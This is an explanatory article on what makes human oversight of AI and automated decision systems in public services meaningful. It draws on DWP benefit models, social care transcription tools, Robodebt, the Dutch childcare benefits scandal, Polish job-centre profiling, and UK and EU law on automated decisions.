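# Human oversight of AI in public services: what makes it meaningful, and who does the checking

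## What does a human in the loop do in a public service?

Human oversight of AI in public services means having people check, correct or stop the AI systems that public bodies use in their dealings with the public. Benefits offices use such systems to pick out claims that may be wrong, and councils use them to write up conversations between social workers and families. Public bodies usually promise that a person stays involved. That person is commonly called a "human in the loop" and must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect.

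The promise of a human in the loop covers a wide range of practice. One caseworker may reread the file, ring the claimant and reject the computer's suggestion, while another has a minute per case and no authority to disagree. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer, meaning whoever does the checking, can find wrong outputs and change what happens as a result. It is nominal when the review exists on paper but rarely can or does change the outcome.

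### Scores, drafts and actions

The system's output determines what a reviewer has to check. A risk score or flag marks a person or case for attention. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most benefits in Britain, is testing a model that flags Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people with low or no earnings. The department says that AI will only help to select the cases and that staff will make all the decisions.

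The department calls these checks Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is accurate. Four weeks before the news of the test, the department said in a written answer (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, because a Targeted Case Review is not a fraud investigation. The word "directly" matters, though, since a model can have a good deal of influence over who is scrutinised without ever making a fraud referral.

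There is a real case for better selection of claims for review. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that 20% of the claims that staff reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, a lower share than DWP had expected. A model that selected claims well would spare some of the people behind the other roughly four in five a review. But poor selection could concentrate reviews on particular groups, and researchers quoted in coverage of the test have warned that some claimants may lose out.

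DWP has a longer record with a model for advances, the early payments that people can request while they wait for their first Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* is a "supervised machine learning classifier", trained on past cases with known outcomes to sort new ones. In its fairness assessment, DWP justifies scoring requests by arguing that it cannot do nothing about fraud, and that demanding evidence from everyone before paying would be inefficient and would burden legitimate claimants. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that the department's top civil servant told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 high-risk requests that a DWP agent then reviewed and rejected. That count covers only the flags that agents upheld. Judging the agents' checking would also require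 knowing how many flagged requests they let through, and how many of those were legitimate.

Checking a summary or draft written by a language model is different from checking a score. A score is one value that staff can later compare with what they find, but a page of prose may hold thirty separate statements about somebody's life, any of which could be wrong, and the most important error may be an omission. A language model is software that generates text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, gives the production of staff training materials as one example of AI use. Drafts of records about individual people matter more to the public. *Transcribing trust* (2025), by Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, lists several British tools that transcribe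 and summarise: Justice Transcribe, the Minute tool for councils, and Magic Notes, a commercial product that social workers use.

An action goes further than either. A chatbot that answers a claimant's question, or an agent that takes steps such as changing a record and sending a letter, affects people before any member of staff has looked. DWP's clearest example is its automated decision-making, some of which may run on fixed rules rather than AI. Andrew Western, a minister at the department, said on 9 February 2026 that DWP uses it in some areas, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The department tells customers when it may have made such a decision in their case and how to ask for a human to review it. As with an AI agent, the human reviews the decision only after it has been made, and only if somebody asks.

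### Where the person stands

AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from New Zealand, gives the usual names for three oversight roles. A human in the loop approves each decision before anyone acts on it. A human on the loop monitors the system's behaviour and outputs while it runs. A human in command shapes how an organisation uses and evaluates the system over time, and can decide against using it at all.

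With the advances model, the agent who opens a flagged request is in the loop. An analyst who checked whether the flags fell more heavily on one group of claimants would be on the loop, and the officials who chose to build the model are in command of it. Each can do things that the others can't. Parker reports that in 2025 NHS England found that many widely used clinical transcription tools did not meet its requirements on data protection and clinical safety, and told providers to stop using those that fell short. Even a doctor who proofread her own notes carefully would not have caught that problem, because nothing in the notes would have shown it.

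The positions also depend on where one draws the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use a lift as an example. If the task is to move the lift to the right floor, no human is in the loop, because lift operators have gone. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and does most of the deciding. They add that people are present throughout an automated system, choosing its design, its training data and the question it is used to answer. Focusing on the last decision, they argue, leads regulators to overlook these people.

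Whether the Universal Credit test has a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant. Staff are involved in deciding what a claimant should receive. For the choice of whom to review, there is a human in the loop only if someone looks at the model's selection before the review begins. That choice matters because the review itself affects the claimant. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a Targeted Case Review for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of these reviews. They expect the scheme to reach millions in the coming years.

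Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) shows how heavy a burden a review can be. The woman, whom the article calls Jane, is 64, and DWP had known since 2018 that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. During a review that began in August 2024, she attempted to take her own life, and her GP told the department that she was a suicide risk. DWP opened another review less than three months after that one ended, although it should wait at least six months. It apologised, then restarted the review in March 2026. It opened yet another on 12 November. There is no evidence that AI selected her claim, but a caseworker who made the correct decision at the end of each review would have done nothing about the harm caused by selecting her.

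### Why frontline staff have discretion

Somebody at DWP could have read the GP's warning and stopped Jane's reviews, and the department finally told her there would be no more on the day a complaints body upheld her second complaint. The power to stop them is an example of discretion, which is the authority to decide, within limits, how a general rule applies to a particular person. Social workers, benefits caseworkers and other frontline professionals all have some discretion.

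They have it because rules must be written in advance. In a medical example from Crootof and colleagues, software that calculates the risk of a treatment may assume that a blood transfusion is available if the patient needs one. That is sensible for almost everybody but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. One could add an exception for that patient, but another will be in a remote clinic with no blood supply, and another will have some circumstance that nobody thought to list. The six-month gap between reviews was a rule of this kind. It was decent for most claimants, but no fixed number of months would have suited Jane, even if staff had kept to it.

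Frontline staff also learn things that never reach a computer in a usable form. A social worker may notice that a man looks at his son before he answers each question. Parker asks whether notes written by software will record only what people say and leave out the silences and body language.

If professionals routinely adjust the system's output, Crootof and colleagues point out, a service loses the consistency and speed for which it bought the system, and it loses accuracy where the system was right. People also bring their own prejudices. This suggests that discretion is justified in unusual cases, so workers need enough time and knowledge to recognize them. At the other extreme, a counter clerk who can only reply "that's all the computer will let me do" knows the claimant's full story but can't act on it.

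### What the person is for

That clerk may still serve a purpose, though not the one the public has in mind. Crootof and colleagues criticise policymakers who see a weakness in an algorithm for tending to add a human and assume that the strengths of the two will combine. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering shorthand for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that nobody can tell whether the human helps until someone says what the human is there to do. They list nine possible roles, and one person may fill several at once. The examples on the right are from benefits and care work.

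| Purpose | What the person is there to do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit a general output to an individual, counter bias | A caseworker sees that "undeclared income" was a repaid loan |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down | A team goes back to manual assessment during a fault |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An officer explains why the council refused a care package |
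| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as more than a set of data | A social worker hears someone out before the council decides |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A named manager signs the assessment |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something about the risk | A policy document names a "human in the loop" |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Staff approve each stopped payment, so one fault cannot stop thousands overnight |
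| "Warm body" | Keep the job in human hands | A union agreement keeps a caseworker on every claim |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | An adviser types in a claimant's answers |

The powers a human in the loop needs depend on the person's purpose. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand how the system reached it, but need not be able to change it. Someone whose role is to take the blame, a "liability sponge", needs no power. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person deserves the responsibility only if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

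Public bodies often assign a human in the loop without settling what that person should do. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, a March 2025 article from an organisation that works with London councils on technology, describes a trend of naming an officer as the human in the loop for a particular system. The officer reviews the output, then corrects it, approves it or uses it to inform a decision. Councils hope the officer will catch errors and keep the system from counting as fully automated, a status with legal consequences. The officer might satisfy the procedure for avoiding that status, at least until someone tests whether the involvement was meaningful, but have neither the time nor the training to catch errors. LOTI repeats a warning from the policy scholar Ben Green about "a false sense of security", which may lead a council to buy riskier systems than it would without an officer in place.

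Even a capable reviewer may lack the information needed to catch an error. Parker describes a study in which Sam Rickman had language models produce 30,000 summaries of real case notes on over 600 people, changing only the person's gender. Google's Gemma model wrote that "Mr Jones" could not get out into the community, but that "Mrs Jones", who had the same problems, managed her daily activities. Meta's Llama 3 treated the two much alike. A social worker who knows Mrs Jones could correct her summary, but can't see the gender pattern without a Mr Jones to compare her with. An analyst could find it by comparing all 30,000 summaries, but wouldn't know how Mrs Jones copes on a bad day.

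Human involvement can just as easily fail to protect people's dignity. When Jane rang the DWP helpline in November, distressed by the latest review, she reached a person who, by her account, told her, "You are getting free money; what are you moaning about?" Speaking to a human gave her none of what a dignitary role is supposed to provide.

These purposes can also conflict. Friction reduces the time that the system saves. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to protect their jobs have every reason to talk about catching errors, and this framing can draw attention away from another remedy, demanding a better algorithm. LOTI acknowledges that residents may prefer a human decision even where it is worse and costs more, and that officers learn about their area by talking to people. Those are legitimate reasons to keep a person involved, but they are not evidence that the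 person will find mistakes.

### One conversation, from recording to decision

In social care, different people serve these purposes at different times. In late 2025, Parker cited an estimate that around a third of social workers were using generative AI tools that can transcribe. In an imaginary example, a social worker visits an 82-year-old woman who has had a fall. The social worker uses an AI tool that records and transcribes their conversation, then drafts an assessment. The woman says, "I can manage the stairs if my daughter's here." People can intervene at seven points.

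1. Before any visit, senior managers decide whether social workers may use the tool, and for which conversations. They can refuse it, or keep it out of the most sensitive interviews.

2. At the start of the visit the social worker explains the recording. The woman can object and either of them can ask for a pause. She may also speak less freely with a recorder running, and no later check will recover what she chose not to say.

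3. The software turns the sound into text. Accents, background noise and people talking over one another all make this harder. The social worker can compare the transcript with the audio, if the service keeps it, and can add what the microphone missed, such as the woman's grip on the banister.

4. A language model condenses the transcript into a draft. It may contain a hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the source material. In this case it does something less conspicuous and writes that she "can manage the stairs". The social worker was in the room and can put the condition back. She has a better chance that afternoon than at the end of the following week.

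5. The social worker approves the draft and files it, and it becomes the official record. When a council says that it has a human in the loop, this is usually the moment it means.

6. A manager signs off the assessment, or a quality assurance officer later checks it in a sample of work against a standard. Either can spot a contradiction or an empty section. "Can manage the stairs" is a clear, plausible sentence, and neither of them has any reason to stop at it without going back to the transcript.

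7. Some months later a funding panel, or a new social worker, uses the record to decide how much help the woman should get. They could ring her and ask about the stairs. If they rely on the file, they will plan for a woman who climbs them alone.

The tool may be used again at that last stage, because many products now write reports or support decisions as well as transcribe. Parker expects mistakes there to be harder to notice than mistakes in a transcript, and to have greater effects. The panel has authority over the woman's care but knows her only from the file. The social worker who visited her at home knows about the daughter, and her best chance to mention this was at the fourth step, when she read the draft.

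## How has human oversight failed in public services?

Three government schemes, in Australia, the Netherlands and Poland, had nobody in the position of the social worker who read the draft about the stairs, who knew the facts and could change the text. Australia's Robodebt took staff out of the process. Dutch officials checked the files that a computer model selected without knowing why it had selected them. Polish clerks could change the category that a computer gave an unemployed person, but hardly ever did. Only the Dutch model learned from data. The other two systems did fixed calculations, which many people would not call AI, but they raise the same question of what a person can do about a wrong result.

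### Robodebt: no reviewer

Robodebt was an Australian government programme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits the government believed it had overpaid. Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, into the programme and reported in July 2023. Her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how staff checked for overpayments before Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income people had declared with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and asked the person if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

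Under Robodebt, a discrepancy was enough for the department to write to people and tell them to go online and explain it. If they did not reply, could not show that the employer's figure was misleading, or agreed that it was their total pay, the system worked out a debt by income averaging.

Averaging spreads a person's pay evenly over the fortnights in a period. For example, a hypothetical woman earns $26,000 between July and December, at $2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her $26,000 in the financial year, which has 26 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid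 by $450 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. The department may add a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her income for July to December, but that doesn't cancel the error, because she claimed no benefit in those months.

The method is reliable only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight of the period. Australian law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that help arrived when people had little or nothing. Employers could report the whole financial year instead of exact dates of work, but one call to the woman's employer would have exposed the mistake.

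The department had designed the scheme so that staff would seldom make or take such calls. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters and told compliance officers to direct people to the website. In some letters, the department asked about pay from five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Other letters went to addresses people had left long ago. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect averaging to settle most cases.

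The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed more than 43 years. Ministers expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these reviews, and the saving depended on keeping staff out of them. Holmes pointed out that officers had already reviewed the most promising files for those years and had probably recovered most of the overpaid money.

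In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. Ministers received a paper in February 2015 that mentioned the need for new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards stated that none was needed and did not mention averaging. Holmes found that officials later used "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. She also found that the outside bodies meant to check the department, including the ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme.

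The trade publication Mortgage Business reported a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Information Age, drawing on the commission's findings, reported that some people borrowed or drew down their pension savings to pay them.

Compensation has taken longer than the scheme lasted. The government settled a class action in 2021 and paid out about $112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm, appealed against that settlement in September 2024. A new settlement worth $548.5 million in total followed, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave people until 6 March 2026 to register for a share. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's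 biggest class action settlement approved*, or $3,800 each on average. Payments were due to start before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Anyone who missed the registration deadline gets nothing from the new settlement, so the remedy, like the scheme, depended on people answering a notice about events years earlier.

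### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a reviewer without reasons

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a mistake at the start can leave a family with a large bill. From 2013 the benefits agency, then part of the tax office, used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications for childcare and housing benefit its staff should check by hand.

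In a July 2020 report, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described how the model worked. The model was trained on past applications known to be correct or incorrect. It compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and produced a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score.

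One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The tax office told the authority that it had used this indicator since 2013, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax office then dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors. The authority ruled that this use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that the fine for privacy breaches in the childcare case was €2.75 million. The €3.7 million fine in the headline was for a separate list of suspected fraudsters.

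Each month the model selected the highest-scoring applications for staff to review, but it did not decide anyone's entitlement. Staff looked at the data and could ask the applicant for an explanation or documents. But the tax office admitted in writing to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the employee handling a case "does not know why the system selects a case". If staff had known, for example, that the distance to the nursery had raised the score, they could have asked about the journey. Because they weren't given a reason, they could only search the whole file for something wrong.

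According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax office could reclaim all the benefit a family had received and stop future payments if a reviewer found that a signature was missing from a childcare contract or that the parents had paid their share of the fees late. Parents who asked which document was missing, or what they had got wrong, often received no answer.

Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a later study of the agency's own manual reviews, reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. The detailed results suggest that this high rate doesn't show the model was accurate. The agency drew a sample of 100 childcare files in which staff had stopped the benefit after the model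 selected it. In 88 of them, the parent hadn't fully answered the agency's letter, and staff had sent a reminder in only six of those. The law required the agency to send a reminder and allow time to respond before it stopped a payment. Many of the "errors" may therefore have been letters that parents hadn't fully answered. If the agency fed such cases back into the model as examples of incorrect applications, it was training the model to find people who don't fully answer letters.

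The study mainly examined whether staff treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. The agency compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 selected in other ways, and found no sign of this. Staff had telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as a nursery, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. They did more often mark the model's cases so that any future change would also go to manual review. The comparison has weaknesses. The agency was studying itself, although two professors validated the design and results, and one of its two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable. It also recorded only the steps staff took, not whether their decisions were right. Still, the results are consistent with the model influencing who was checked and the agency's general rules making the checks harsh.

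Repayment demands easily reached tens of thousands of euros. According to Amnesty International, the tax office also applied the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default to parents it had marked as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000. It did not check what they had intended, and the label barred them from repaying in instalments. Families went bankrupt or lost their homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud.

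Official findings give the risk model a smaller part in the scandal than many accounts do. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), for example, puts a "risk-detection algorithm" at the base of the tax office's anti-fraud policy and estimates that the office mistook 26,000 people for deliberate fraudsters. But a separate team hunted organised fraud, often by investigating childcare providers and the parents who used them. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the tax office said that this team did not use the model to choose its cases, though it sometimes looked up the scores afterwards. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had already come forward.

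Officials also discriminated without using the model. In one case that Amnesty International recounts, they responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality by investigating all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

Even the number of victims is in doubt. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The number of recognised cases is therefore only a rough measure of the harm the model did.

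### Polish job centres: a reviewer without time or backing

In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system in almost 350 job centres, which did not have enough money to help everyone. The system, which Jędrzej Niklas describes in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of information. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. The rest came from an interview in which a clerk asked open-sounding questions but had to match each answer to an item on a list. The list for "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?" had 22 items. The system gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, and the total determined the person's profile.

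The profile then determined what help a person could apply for. Between 2% and 5% of people, those closest to finding work, went into the first profile. Two thirds went into the second, which received most of the resources. The remaining 30% or so went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes this group as formally excluded from most programmes, with no way to appeal against the profile.

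The labour ministry presented the system as advice, and clerks had the final say on whether to accept or refuse the profile it computed. Early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch show that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Mostly, clerks did not have time to consider cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision, and accepting the profile carried no such risk. The ministry also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way.

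A low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are failing, since they would also rarely override a very good system. In this case, though, the government's own evaluation found that 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Staff with that opinion of the system are unlikely to have agreed with 99% of its results.

The rate may also understate clerks' influence, because a clerk could change the score by picking a different item from the list of 22, without refusing a profile. Niklas found that practice varied by area. In many areas the computer in effect determined the outcome, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person.

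Psychologists have run many experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, and it may have played a part here. But the Polish clerks also had reasons to accept the profile that were unrelated to trust in the computer. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, criticises earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking. It groups the influences on clerks' oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If the clerks accepted profiles mainly because of the queue and their supervisor, training them to be more sceptical would have made little difference.

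People outside the job centres ended the scheme. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules using freedom of information law and, in one dispute, by going to court. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), which ruled unanimously in 2018, on formal grounds, that Parliament should have specified in the statute what data the system could use instead of leaving this to the government. After the ruling, the government proposed a law to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

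### What a better reviewer could have changed

The reviewers in these cases lacked different things, but in every case there were also faults in both the calculation or model and the policy and law around it.

| | Robodebt | Dutch risk model | Polish profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer did | Spread annual pay evenly over fortnights | Ranked applications by their likeness to past incorrect ones | Added up points and assigned one of three profiles |
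| Position of the reviewer | No officer checked most of the debts | Staff decided each case without knowing why it was in front of them | Clerks could refuse the profile but had little time and feared blame |
| Fault in the calculation or model | Gave wrong results for people whose pay varied | Treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of error | Put some disadvantaged groups in the lowest profile more often |
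| Fault in policy or law | Averaging had no legal basis, and people had to disprove the debt | Small mistakes could cost a family all its benefit | Parliament had not set the data, and the lowest profile got little help |

The calculation at the centre of Robodebt was a simple division, and dividing $26,000 by 26 gives the same false debt whether a clerk or a computer does it. In 2015, before the online system opened, staff ran a manual version of the scheme, and they too relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when somebody did not respond. Yet commentators often treat Robodebt as an AI failure with human oversight as the obvious remedy. Sanders (2023), in *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*, writes that the government "used AI" to recover payments. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the commission's message as "There should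 have been a human in the loop".

The old compliance officers were useful because they had to look for evidence before accusing anybody, and could compel employers to provide it. Bringing them back without changing the rule would have corrected some debts but left the scheme unlawful. The commission's recommendations on automated decisions went beyond adding a reviewer. According to IDM, they included a clear route for people to seek a review, a plain public explanation of how a system works, and access to its rules for independent experts.

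Polish clerks could have done more good with more time and their managers' support. A clerk who knew that a disabled man had a realistic job offer, for example, could have moved him out of the third profile. But the profiles rationed a fixed amount of help, so each such correction would have left less for somebody else. Clerks also couldn't have noticed from their own cases that the scoring put rural residents at a disadvantage across the country; it took an auditor to find that. Overriding individual profiles couldn't have made up for the missing statute either.

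If Dutch officials had known the reasons for a high score, they could have asked better questions, and some might have objected to the use of citizenship. But they would still have worked under rules that the agency applied strictly until the end of 2019. The courts gave them little reason to be lenient. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld decisions against parents. The head of the data protection authority called these rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness", as quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). A parliamentary inquiry concluded in February 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

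The agency stopped using the risk model for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law. By the end of 2024 it was piloting a new one for housing benefit. Dienst Toeslagen now acknowledges that selecting people by model carries a risk of bias and indirect discrimination. It insists that staff must always assess the selected applications by hand, which they also did with the old model.

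## When does the law count human involvement as meaningful?

The special rules on automated decisions in European data protection law apply only to decisions made entirely by computer. The manual assessment that Dienst Toeslagen insists on can catch errors, but it can also take a decision outside these rules. The claimant then loses certain rights, so it matters how much an official has to do before a decision no longer counts as fully automated.

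### When a score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22, as quoted in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs the decision for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Public bodies mostly depend on authorisation by law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

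An agency could try to get around the word "solely" by having an official give final approval to an automated decision. European regulators rejected this in guidelines adopted in 2018. They wanted the official's involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the official to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a less obvious case, in which one organisation ran the computer and another employed the human. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant, named in the court papers only as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

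The court ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges reasoned that, on SCHUFA's reading, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, had not made the decision. Dutch parents were in much the same position when the official handling their case did not know why the system had selected it.

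The judges did not define "strongly", and their case concerned a private company and a loan, but their reasoning applies fairly easily to public services. Polish clerks accepted more than 99% of the profiles their computer produced, and a court would have little difficulty calling that strong reliance. The Dutch risk model is a harder case because its score determined who was checked, while staff decided what the family received and left the benefit unchanged in 30% to 40% of the cases. To bring that model under Article 22, a parent would have to show that being picked for a check was itself a significant effect.

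Getting Article 22 wrong can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects the article with an €825 million fine for the taxi company Uber.

### The UK's new definition

Britain kept the GDPR as the "UK GDPR" when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The old rules still govern decisions made before then. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

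Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR (*Rights of the data subject*), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health or reliability. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect for the person or a similarly significant one. Police forces work under a parallel provision, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which has the same test of human involvement, but under it a decision is significant only if such an effect is adverse.

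Article 22B keeps something close to the old ban for sensitive information, including data about health and ethnicity. An organisation can automate a significant decision that uses such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and either a law or a contract calls for the decision. This restriction covers much of social care, since a council can hardly assess somebody's need for help without information about their health.

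For all other significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A claimant has to know about these rights and use them to get a person involved after the decision.

Ministers can also adjust the definition. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may make regulations declaring that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in specified cases. A future government could use this power to rule out approvals made in thirty seconds, or to count a type of approval as meaningful even when research suggests that the people giving it catch few errors.

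### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

"Meaningful" has no further definition in the Act. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has filled it in with draft guidance, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) contains the most detailed official test in Britain. (ADM is short for automated decision-making.) According to the draft, the person involved should:

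- review the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every person the organisation makes a decision about, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks as a substitute, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing or building the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither does entering the data. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision, while somebody can still change it.

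These conditions are sensible for deciding whether a human was meaningfully involved in Mrs Smith's own case, but they leave out much of the oversight that could have helped in the failures in Australia, the Netherlands and Poland. An analyst who found that a model marked rural residents down would not count towards "meaningful human involvement" in this sense, because the analyst doesn't decide individual cases. Nor would a quality assurance officer who reads one file in twenty, or a senior manager who keeps a tool out of sensitive interviews. The legal test covers the human in the loop but not the human on the loop or in command. A council that worked only to this test could spend its whole checking budget on case-by-case approvals.

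Some decisions fail these criteria even though a person is involved, as the ICO showed when it looked at recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who bought software that scores job applicants. Most believed that the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the ICO found that many decisions were in practice solely automated. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every application, but reads the green ones carefully, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

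The same manager using the same tool can be meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others. The candidates the software scores low get the least attention. Any service that ranks people for help has the same problem. If a care team works down a computer-ranked list of referrals and never reaches the bottom, the people there have had an automated decision, though the team is unlikely to think of it as one.

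A service has to identify the decision before it can ask whether a human took part in it. The ICO defines "decision" broadly, to include a conclusion that may influence what somebody does next. In *What is ADM?* (2026), it warns that organisations that misidentify the decision are more likely to misjudge the human involvement too. For the Universal Credit model, a lot depends on whether choosing a claim for review counts as a significant decision.

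Under the current draft, there is a respectable argument that everyone the model selects should receive the Article 22C safeguards. The ICO lists a person's finances and access to benefits among the things to consider, and says that significance depends on context, particularly for people at risk. DWP could argue that a review is only a check and changes nobody's rights, and for most claimants that may be right. But the ICO also advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they cannot reliably tell whom a decision will seriously affect. DWP would find it hard to claim that it can tell, given what repeated reviews did to Jane, the woman whose GP had warned the department that she was a suicide risk.

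The ICO doesn't regard a system as making a decision when it merely applies a rule that a person set in advance, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. This exception is awkward because Robodebt also applied a rule that people had set in advance. Robodebt would probably still count as making decisions, because its averaging produced a judgement about what each person had earned, and the ICO accepts that a system need not be complex to count. But a department that wanted to avoid the law on automated decisions could try to argue that the exception covers its system.

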